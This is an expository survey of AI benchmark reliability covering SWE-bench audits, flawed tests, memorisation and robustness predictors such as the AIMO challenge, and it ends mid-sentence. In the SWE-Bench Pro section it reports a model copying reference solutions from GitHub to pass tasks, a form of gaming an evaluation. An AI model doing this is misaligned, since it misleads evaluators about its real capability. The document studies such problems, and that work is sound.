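A useful rule from *Relic* (2026) is that a benchmark can fairly hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the task is to write a program that reads any valid JSON file, the grader can use a JSON file the model has never seen, but it can't require the program to read YAML, another format, unless that is in the instructions.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested added requirements separately from the bug fix. They collected requests that reviewers had made on real code changes, such as keeping an old interface working. They then inserted bugs into 75 Python projects to create 303 tasks where a similar request would make sense. In one task, the program silently accepts an unsupported data type when it should raise an error, and the added requirement is that the error message must name the type.

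Each task has one test for the bug and another for the requirement. For each task, He and colleagues also wrote one patch that passes only the bug test and one that passes both. These patches show that the requirement is separate from the bug and can be met.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Also met the requirement | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
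| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |

In total, 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug broke the added requirement. The models had received this requirement in writing, so these are failures to follow instructions. They don't show that the bug fixes were wrong or that the original SWE-bench scores were inflated, since SWE-bench didn't include such requirements.

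He and colleagues also ran the models without telling them the requirement. The published rates imply that about 706 patches then fixed the bug and 49% of these broke the requirement, compared with 34% when the models were told about it. Reporting only the 49% would fault the models for breaking many requirements they were never given. Stating the requirement also seems to have made the tasks harder, as fewer patches fixed the bug, although each model tried each version only once.

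Some requirements are reasonable even though the instructions don't state them. For example, developers expect a fix to follow the project's conventions. *TestJack* (2026) calls an unstated requirement ambiguous if most models that otherwise passed the task ignored it. It finds at least one such requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. This rule is easy to apply, but it also labels a reasonable requirement ambiguous if most models wrongly ignored it.

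Asking a project's maintainers to review patches is more realistic, but their decisions combine several standards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness with human work, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had adopted. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that didn't fix the problem. The models, from 2024 and 2025, also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would. The result is therefore better evidence of how useful the patches were than of how many were incorrect.

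### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers checked each task.

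They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one issue is a request for a tool to use Python's type hints in its diagrams, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so any patch without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the issue didn't describe. One issue describes a single missing answer in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other issues that the developers had fixed at the same time.

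*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the 59.4% applies only to this group of hard tasks. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible and the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found that some of the tasks were in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible. One of these required a new setting, edit_only, that the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

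Flawed tests and memorisation therefore make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the gold patch passes, while one that solves the problem independently usually fails. A faulty answer key has the same effect when it matches a memorised answer.

### What low scores on SWE-Bench Pro mean

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Leading systems at first scored much lower on it than on Verified. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the best score was 78.8% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro. This 33-point gap is not necessarily a measure of how much memorisation had raised scores on Verified.

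But the tasks on Pro are also harder. The average fix changes 107 lines in four files, compared with about 17 lines in METR's sample from Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The main problems were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that covered too little.

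If 30% of the tasks were impossible, a system that solved 78.8% of the others would score 55%. Faulty tasks could therefore account for up to 24 points of the gap, even without harder tasks or memorisation. The real figure is probably smaller, because some of the broken tasks have weak tests that let wrong patches pass, and Verified has faulty tasks too.

High scores on Pro also need careful interpretation. The best score was 80.3% at the time of the audit, so if the 30% estimate is right, that system must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the missing details or remembered them. Agents with internet access could also look up the answer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub,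 the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89. Many of the repairs only fixed the grading software, but 141 of the repaired or removed tasks had tests that depended on unstated requirements. When engineers corrected the instructions for one of these tasks, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original had to solve it using only the new instructions.

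On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of eleven systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, they scored 98.0% and 52.9%. Almost all the remaining tasks are therefore solvable, but it is unclear how much the repairs raised scores, because the models are also newer. Running an older model on both versions would help to separate the effect of the repairs from that of newer models. Dan and colleagues also used failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, which could favour those models. The advantage should be small, since this step flagged only 39 tasks that an earlier check had missed.

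Repairing a task's instructions can make the task easier than intended if the new wording reveals too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) notes that, to remove ambiguity, some benchmarks supply names or requirements taken from the reference solution. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks in Pro whose instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests.

### Regrading patches that failed

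In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) regraded patches to look for the opposite error, correct patches that overly strict tests had rejected. In one task, a Django date selector crashes when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch can stop the crash by returning the date as entered, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, but that patch fails the test.

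To find tasks with overly strict tests, Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the instructions and tests and judge whether a reasonable fix could fail. They flagged a task only if both models judged that it could. On tasks not used to develop the method, it flagged 100 of the 112 that human reviewers had found too strict and 4 of the 94 that seemed fine. These were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

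The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. On Verified, the top 30 systems solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That gap could mean the tests were unfair or the flagged tasks were harder, so Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests to check.

Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the unstated requirements in the flagged tasks. Each new set of tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the gold patch and patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 1,331 (61%) passed the new tests, or about a third of all the failures by these 30 systems.

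More patches pass looser tests even if the old tests were fair. When Claude had to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong in the same way. When Claude could choose to leave the tests alone, it changed none of the tests for the unflagged tasks. But Claude was also one of the two judges, so this result is only partly independent of their verdicts.

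METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. However, the sample was small and came from older models, and the maintainers applied a higher standard because they had to be willing to adopt the patch.

If all 1,331 patches counted as correct, each system would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 systems would change rank, by up to ten places. With Yu and colleagues' stricter tests, the average system lost about 73 tasks. These two errors affect different patches but could partly cancel out in a total score, so a system's score on Verified can be roughly right even if many of its individual passes and failures are wrong.

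### Hiding the familiar parts of a repository

Regrading can't tell us whether a model found a correct fix by reasoning or remembered it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by changing what the model sees while keeping the bug and the tests the same. They made four kinds of change:

- They reworded the issue.
- They replaced the names of files, functions and classes. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, for example. A translator converts the model's commands back to the original names.
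- They changed the order of functions within files.
- They rewrote the code around the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

| Model | Original | Reworded issue | New names | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, but new names lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was tested with all four changes on 300 tasks chosen for the strongest signs of memorisation, and its score fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. The models also took many more actions. In one Django task, the count rose from 37 to 217, although the final patch was the same. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent more than 80% of their extra actions exploring the repository.

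This suggests that the models were familiar with these projects, but not necessarily that they had memorised particular fixes. A programmer who has used Django for years would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it. New names can also make code harder for a newcomer. Replacing "QuerySet", which partly describes what the code does, with "LedgerSuite" would be misleading.

To check whether the four changes simply make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them all to 110 tasks that people had created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of these tasks both with and without the changes. If the changes had lowered its log-odds of success as much as they did on Verified, it would have solved about 13 tasks instead of 19. The number of actions it took rose by 8% on the new tasks, compared with 76% on Verified. Both results are some evidence that the changes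 don't simply make tasks harder, but with so few solved tasks, a smaller effect on the score could easily go unnoticed.

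## Predicting which correct answers will survive

Building and checking variants takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to know from the original test alone which correct answers are likely to fail on them. The obvious sign is stability. A model that solves a problem on every run and in every wording seems more likely to have a working method than one whose answer sometimes changes.

### Measuring agreement

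There are two common ways to turn a set of answers into a single number. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use the share of answers that match the most common one:

$$\text{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}.$$

PC stands for paraphrase consistency, $k$ is the number of paraphrases, and $n_a$ is how many times the model gave answer $a$. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, use the share of pairs of answers that agree:

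$$\frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{k(k-1)}.$$

In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E for a competition problem about a complex number. On seven rewrites with the same right answer, it chose E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer to the other two. The most common answer, A, made up 3 of the 7, so the first formula gives 43%. For the second formula, the two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so 4 of the 21 pairs match, or 19%. Unreadable answers count as disagreeing with everything, including each other.

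Both formulas also work for repeated runs of the unchanged question. If seven such runs gave E four times and A three times, 9 of 21 pairs would agree, or 43%. Comparing that with the 19% for the rewrites would show how much of the disagreement came from the wording. Both figures have to come from the same formula and the same number of answers, because the two formulas have different scales. A model that guesses at random among five options gives matching answers in 20% of pairs on average, but its PC@7 can't fall below 29% because at least two of the seven answers must match.

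Neither formula includes the answer to the original question. In another of Bao and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option on the original and the right one on all seven rewrites, so its agreement was perfect. Counting how many rewrites repeat the original answer is a more sensible way to predict whether that answer will last.

This risks circularity. A correct answer that the model repeats on all seven rewrites has survived them by definition, so a prediction based on those rewrites needs to be checked on other variants.

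### Consistent answers can be wrong

Flouro and Chadwick give an example of stability without accuracy. They compressed a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by removing about a third of its parameters and retraining it. They asked both versions for the largest planet in ten different wordings. The original gave answers such as Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its PC@10 was 20%. The compressed version answered "the sun" six times, which raised its PC@10 to 60%.

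The example isn't typical of the results. Compression lowered average consistency from 44% to 23% on 50 factual prompts, but raised it slightly, from 30% to 32%, on 50 GSM8K problems. Still, the example shows why a consistency score needs to be reported with an accuracy score.

Starting only from correct answers avoids this problem on the original question, but a memorised answer would still be wrong on variants with a different answer. High agreement across rewrites is therefore a reason to expect a correct answer to survive further rewrites, but a much weaker reason to expect it to survive variants that are harder or have different numbers.

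### Whether unstable answers come from hard problems

Bao and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour on a problem reveals how hard the problem is for other models. They ran eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of two collections of American competition problems, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty for each model as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong.

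Disagreement across rewrites had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC. That could simply mean that models are inconsistent on problems they get wrong, which would be no help in choosing between correct answers. So the more interesting result covers only the problems that the model itself had solved:

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across seven rewrites | 0.42 | 0.55 |
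| Variety of answers in seven runs of the unchanged question | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Length of the solution | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Even among the problems it answered correctly, a model tended to be less consistent on those that other models failed. The length of its solution was at least as informative, and takes no extra work to obtain because the model has already written the solution. The comparison is inexact because the first two signals were available for only four models on each collection, while the other two were available for all eight.

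A problem's difficulty for other models doesn't determine whether a correct answer will survive, because a model may solve a hard problem reliably with a method the others lack, or solve an easy one by luck. Bao and colleagues could use their data to test survival more directly. For each solved problem, they could use the model's answers to three of the rewrites to predict its success on the other four.

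Their measure of difficulty is also imprecise. When they split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty estimates correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. Even a very good signal would therefore correlate only modestly with measured difficulty on HARP.

### Predicting failures from the original answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured survival directly in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 399 of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each question had six published rewrites. Some only rearranged the sentence, for example into the form "It was X that...", while others added irrelevant information. The model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

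Of the 2,394 rewrites of correctly answered questions, 193 (8%) led to a wrong answer. These failures affected 93 of the 399 questions. If every rewrite had the same 8% risk of failure, we would expect about 158 questions to have at least one. The failures were therefore concentrated on certain questions, which makes prediction possible.

The simplest predictor was the answer margin, the gap between the model's internal score for the right option and its score for the closest wrong one. Hu and colleagues measured it on the original question. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here because always predicting survival would be right 92% of the time.

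| Model | Margin alone | Margin and two internal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The two internal measures are how far the rewrite has shifted the model's activations by a certain layer, and how much that shift grows over the next few layers. They improve the ranking considerably, but they require running the model on the rewrite. For Qwen3-32B, the second measurement comes after layer 54 of 64, when the model has almost finished computing its answer. The measures help explain why some rewrites cause failures, but they aren't much use for forecasting them. Only the margin can be used to predict failures before the rewrite exists.

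We can't use the margin to predict which rewrite will fail, because it is the same for all six. This matters, since the model also got some rewrites right for 92 of the 93 affected questions. A later experiment suggests that failures also depend on other details, such as the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues presented rewritten questions from ReClor, a test of logical reasoning about short passages, with the options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four.

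Hu and colleagues also applied the predictor they had fitted on MMLU to ReClor without refitting it. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of answers by margin alone held up on this second test, with an AUC of 0.956 compared with 0.926 for the combined predictor. A different combination of the same measures reached 0.978, but they developed it after seeing the first result. The predicted risks were also much too high, averaging 10% when only 15 of the 604 rewrites (2.5%) failed. With so few failures, all of these figures are uncertain.

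Some of the MMLU rewrites changed the meaning of the question. In an AI-assisted check of 100 questions, every example from three of the six kinds of rewrite failed the check. This doesn't seem to explain the results, because the failure rate for correct answers was 8.6% on rewrites that passed the check and 7.4% on those that didn't, and the AUC was about the same for both. But the check used default decisions for some kinds of rewrite, so its labels are preliminary.

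It is less clear whether the margin would work for a model that reasons before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, so the gap between the options may be large even when its reasoning could easily have led to a different answer.

### How the definition of survival changes the result

A prediction also depends on what counts as surviving. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, using greedy decoding. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, while GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 under two definitions. The third column uses the stricter definition, a right answer to every version of a question. The last column gives the share of correct answers that fail the looser definition, under which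 only the most common result across the versions has to be right.

| Benchmark | Right on the original | Right on every version | Correct answers lost by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 5.8% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% | 1.9% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 4.4% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 lost 2% of its correct answers by majority vote across paraphrases, but about 26% if failing a single paraphrase counted as a loss. Questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average, so a 3.4% failure rate on each paraphrase would produce the larger figure. A predictor that works under one definition may fail under the other, because the single-failure definition depends heavily on rare failures.

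It also depends heavily on the quality of the paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. When people reviewed a sample from GSM8K, they agreed with the automatic checks 92.4% of the time. If the other 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty, about half of the questions would have at least one.

The scores suggest that some of the GSM8K paraphrases were unsound. Ten model settings got at least 94% of the original questions right, but all ten got every version right for only 67% to 74% of the questions. Qwen3-32B with reasoning did much better on the harder MATH-500, where it solved all the originals and got every version right for 94% of the questions. Another possible explanation is that the MATH-500 questions had fewer paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second model checking the paraphrases, which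 raised human agreement to about 98%. They report that a substantial gap remained between the best and worst cases.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition in which researchers use a model's internal workings to predict whether its correct answers will survive. It is a companion to the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must say whether the model's success is "robust" or "spurious". They may use the model's weights, activations and token probabilities. One track covers the top models and another covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

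The organisers planned to use 180 problems, half of them unpublished. Mathematicians turned the solutions into templates similar to those of GSM-Symbolic, from which the organisers could generate variants. There are seven kinds of change:

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | Rewrites the problem in other words |
| Rename | Changes the names of variables or people |
| Domain | Moves the same mathematics to another setting |
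| Distract | Adds plausible but irrelevant information |
| Typos | Adds harmless typing or formatting errors |
| Expert perturbation | Uses mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions to mislead, without changing the answer |
| Expert no-solution | Makes the problem unsolvable |

Under the original proposal, a success was spurious if the model failed most of the variants. The published labels follow a different rule, which applies only if the model always solves the original. The organisers measure how far the model's accuracy falls for each kind of change and take the largest drop. They label the success robust if that drop is at most 10 percentage points and spurious if it is at least 25, and they leave cases in between unlabelled. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) checked this rule against all 82 published cases.

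Taking the worst of seven results gives chance more opportunities to affect the label. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of success on every variant and makes ten attempts at each kind of change. It would get the label "robust" only 53% of the time, "spurious" 8% of the time, and no label otherwise. Leaving out the unclear cases keeps most of this noise out of the labels, but it probably also makes a predictor more accurate on the labelled cases than it would be on ordinary problems.

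Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple predictors on one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69.2% of the time, and one that read the model's activations was right 58.4% of the time at its best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Ishraq and colleagues found that the activation classifier averaged 50.1% across layers and reached 55.2% when the layer was chosen without looking at the test cases. Much of its apparent success therefore came from choosing the best layer after seeing the test results.

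The proposal scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop for 11 December. The results below come from the labelled examples and validation cases that entrants used before the final test.

### The difficulty probe

Ishraq and colleagues entered a method that predicts robustness from how long a model would need to think about a problem. They had noticed that whenever two models had a label for the same problem, the labels matched. This suggested that robustness, as the challenge defines it, depends more on the problem than on the model, so an estimate of difficulty might predict it.

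They built the predictor, which they call the difficulty probe, in four steps:

1. They had Qwen3.5-4B solve 497 olympiad problems twice each and recorded the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote.
2. They gave the same problems to each of the four small models in the challenge and recorded its activations as it read the problem, before it wrote anything.
3. For each layer, they fitted a linear formula that predicts Qwen's solution length from these activations.
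4. For a new problem, they average the predictions from all the layers. If the expected solution is shorter than a threshold, they predict that the model's success is robust.

For a given model and problem, the average is

$$\text{expected log-length} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(w_j\cdot z_j + b_j\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of layers and $z_j$ is the model's average activation at layer $j$, put on a standard scale. The weights $w_j$ and constant $b_j$ come from step 3. On problems left out of the fitting, predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79.

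None of these steps uses a robustness label, but labels did influence the predictor in two ways. The idea that shorter solutions go with robust successes came from the 34 labelled cases for small models, which were later used to test the probe. The thresholds came from the hidden validation cases. When Ishraq and colleagues submitted "spurious" for every case, they scored 7 out of 14. Changing only Qwen3.5-4B's cases to "robust" raised the score to 8, so Qwen3.5-4B had one more robust case than spurious. They worked out that it had five cases in total, so three were robust, and they set its threshold to call 60% of problems robust.

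The table shows the number of correct predictions. The first baseline makes the same prediction for every answer from a given model, and the second uses only the length of the problem text.

| Predictor | Labelled, small models (34) | Labelled, gpt-oss-120b (37) | Hidden, small track (14) | Hidden, main track (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for each model | 18 | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Problem length | 24 | 27 | Not reported | 12 |
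| Difficulty probe | 28 | 26 | 10 | 14 |

The first baseline was poorly suited to the 34 labelled cases, which makes the probe's lead over it look large. The baseline called every success by two of the models spurious, because most of their hidden cases were spurious. In the labelled set, however, 67% and 78% of those two models' successes were robust. Calling them all robust instead would have raised the baseline's score from 18 to at least 24. The probe's thresholds came from the same hidden cases, so they were probably too strict as well.

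The probe predicted four more cases correctly than problem length did. Even if the probe was right every time the two disagreed, a 4-to-0 split in either direction would happen 12.5% of the time with fair coin tosses. Ishraq and colleagues' confidence interval for the difference just excludes zero, but the coin-toss calculation is the safer guide with so few disagreements. The result for gpt-oss-120b adds no support. That model was too large to load in the competition's software environment, so the researchers applied Qwen's probe to its problems, and the probe did no better than problem length.

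The predictor may not need the model's internal states. A formula based only on the words in the problem ranked the 34 cases almost as well, with an AUC of 0.87 versus 0.88, although the internal states predicted solution length better on other problems. When Ishraq and colleagues shifted Qwen's activations in the direction that the probe scores as harder, its solutions didn't get longer. The probe may therefore detect something that accompanies long solutions but doesn't cause them, though the experiment covered only one layer and one size of shift.

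### The reversal on MATH

The relationship reversed on a second set of problems, from MATH. Ishraq and colleagues had 137 labelled cases, all for the small DeepSeek model. The probe's AUC was 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the problems it rated easier were less often robust.

They trace most of the reversal to how the labels were made. On MATH, moving a problem to another setting lowered the model's accuracy by at least 25 points in 86% of cases, far more often than any other change did. But the organisers had applied this change to 88% of the easiest problems and only 45% of the hardest, so easy problems had more chances to be labelled "spurious". On the 39 problems that never received this change, easier problems were again more robust. This explanation is plausible, but they chose those 39 problems after seeing the reversal, so it still needs a test on new data.

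### Noticing a contradiction is a different skill

In the competition's own problems, a different change, adding a contradictory premise, mattered most. It had this effect in 43% of cases across eight systems, compared with 10% or less for surface changes such as rewording. Ishraq and colleagues conclude that contradictory premises decide most of the competition's labels, though the estimate comes from only seven problems.

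Suppose someone adds to the duck problem that Janet has 15 eggs left after breakfast. This contradicts the rest of the problem, since she started with 16 and ate three, which leaves 13. The right response is to point this out. A model fails the challenge if it overlooks the new sentence and repeats its original answer of 18.

A stable answer therefore helps with six of the seven changes and hurts with the other, which may be why measured stability didn't help in the challenge. Ishraq and colleagues tested answer agreement across rewrites as a predictor, which took about 28,000 tokens per problem and had an AUC of 0.46. There were few labelled cases, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But whether an answer stays the same is unlikely to predict whether a model will detect that no answer exists.

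A student who has practised hundreds of sound textbook problems may solve new ones correctly and still miss a contradiction, because textbook problems rarely contain any. Missing it wouldn't mean the student's correct answers were lucky or memorised. Conversely, a model that calls every odd-looking problem unsolvable would pass the part of the test that checks for this without being better at mathematics.

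Ishraq and colleagues also tested the models on other contradictory problems. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens in 79% of its attempts. In a further study with a larger token limit, Qwen identified 23% of contradictions in the fifth of problems whose text was most familiar to it and 39% in the least familiar fifth. Familiarity with a problem may make a model less likely to check its premises, but the link was weaker among problems of similar length, where it could have been due to chance.

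A simple solution would be to use two labels, one for whether the model still answers correctly after the six changes that preserve the answer, and another for whether it recognises an unsolvable problem. Researchers could then see which label a predictor predicts.

### Whether stability carries over to other behaviour

People sometimes want to use a test to predict what a model will do in quite different situations. Mikaelson and colleagues studied this using attitudes to risk, where there is no right answer to check. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (play money) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times to estimate the sure amount that a model treats as equal to the gamble. A model that chooses only by average payoff should treat 10 tokens as equal to the gamble.

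They then measured how much this value varied when they repeated the same prompt and when they changed details that shouldn't matter. The table gives the variation in tokens, and smaller numbers mean more stability. The first column is a standard deviation, and the others are differences between the highest and lowest values.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Prompt restructured | Gamble or sure amount listed first |
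|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.950 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 has the largest variation of the four, so it is the least stable by these measures, although the study's text describes it as the most stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are generally more stable on this task and more consistent across different kinds of decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, treated many situations as purely numerical gambles, whatever the payoff and even when legal constraints applied. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to the situation. In this small group, models that were more stable on the narrow test were also more consistent across wider ones.

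Mikaelson and colleagues attribute both to the same habit of calculating the average payoff and choosing the larger one. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.1 at 9.29, much closer to the average payoff. If this explanation is right, we should expect the models' behaviour to carry over to situations that look like arithmetic problems. It is much weaker evidence of how an AI agent would decide whether to get round a restriction, since nobody gives the agent the odds. Mikaelson and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that choices between lotteries will predict risky behaviour by agents, and they leave the question to later research.

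Consistency also isn't always desirable. A sensible adviser would take more risks with play money than with someone's medical treatment. A model that gives the same answer in both cases is predictable but may be wrong in one of them.

### How to validate a predictor on a second set

The difficulty probe and the answer margin both did well on the data that suggested them, but only the margin kept its value on a second set. A fair test needs to separate the two sets carefully:

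1. Define survival before looking at any results. State which changes count, how many variants the model has to get right, and the re-run baseline. Keep unsolvable problems separate.
2. Use the first set to choose the predictor, its direction and its threshold. Count every version tried, including the layers and formulas that didn't work.
3. Fix all of these choices. Then collect a second set from a different source, with at least one kind of change that was absent from the first. All variants of a problem should stay in the same set.
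4. Apply each kind of change equally often to easy and hard problems, to avoid the imbalance that affected the MATH labels.
5. Measure the predictor on the original questions, or on rewrites that play no part in judging survival.
6. Compare it with cheap alternatives on the same cases. These should include one constant verdict, the length of the question, the length of the model's solution and its agreement with itself on repeated runs.
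7. Report how well it ranks the answers and whether its predicted risks match the actual failure rates. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling source problems.

The third step matters because even strong evidence from the first set can mislead. Ishraq and colleagues tried twelve measures of how familiar a problem's text was to the model. The best had an AUC of 0.87 and remained highly significant after a correction for the number of attempts. But it predicted only 4 of the 14 hidden cases correctly, while a simpler measure that had failed their first check predicted 10.

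Fourteen cases are too few to tell which measure is better. Ishraq and colleagues estimate that detecting effects of the size they saw would take 63 to 320 labelled cases, but most of their tests had 33 to 61. A second set should therefore contain a few hundred correctly answered problems. If the failure rate is 2.5%, as on ReClor, even 400 variants would include only about ten failures, so researchers should base the set's size on how many failures they expect.

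## Deciding between robustness and overfitting

Most patterns of results in a retest have at least two plausible explanations. For each of six common patterns, the table gives the most likely explanation, the main alternative, and a test that would help distinguish them.

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | Main rival | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes paraphrases but fails with new numbers | It remembers answers or depends on the original values | The new arithmetic is harder | Use numbers of similar size, and count the wrong answers that match the original answer |
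| One model family falls further than equally able peers | That family is overfitted to the original test | The variant's format or topics suit that family badly | Make the same edits to questions written after the models' training |
| All models fall by similar amounts and keep their order | The variant is harder | All the models have memorised the original to a similar degree | Give both versions to people, or to models older than the original test |
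| All models fail the same items | Those items are faulty | Those items are very hard | Have experts solve them without seeing the answer key |
| The drop matches the measured difficulty shift | Added difficulty, with no sign of overfitting | The solvers used to measure the shift had memorised the originals too | Measure the shift again with solvers who have seen neither version |
| The drop is not significant | The model may be robust | The test is too small, or the variant can't reveal memorisation | Compare the drop with a margin fixed beforehand, and run a positive control |

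GSM1k produced the second pattern and the ImageNet rebuild the third.

Researchers should remove faulty items before they estimate how much harder the variant is. They need both steps to tell whether one model's score has fallen more than the added difficulty explains.

Making the same edits to new questions, as Chen and colleagues did with programming tasks, is often the most informative way to separate added difficulty from memorisation, but it takes many questions. If the drops on the old and new questions each come from 500 pairs and have a standard error of 1.4 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.0. The true difference would have to be about 5.6 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result.

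### Why a non-significant drop does not show robustness

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and a variant of each. It gets 30 variants wrong after answering the originals correctly, and 20 right after missing the originals, so its score falls by 2 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is not significant. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly take such a result to mean there is no effect. With few enough questions, even a large drop would not be significant.

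A confidence interval shows what the data can rule out. The standard error of the drop is

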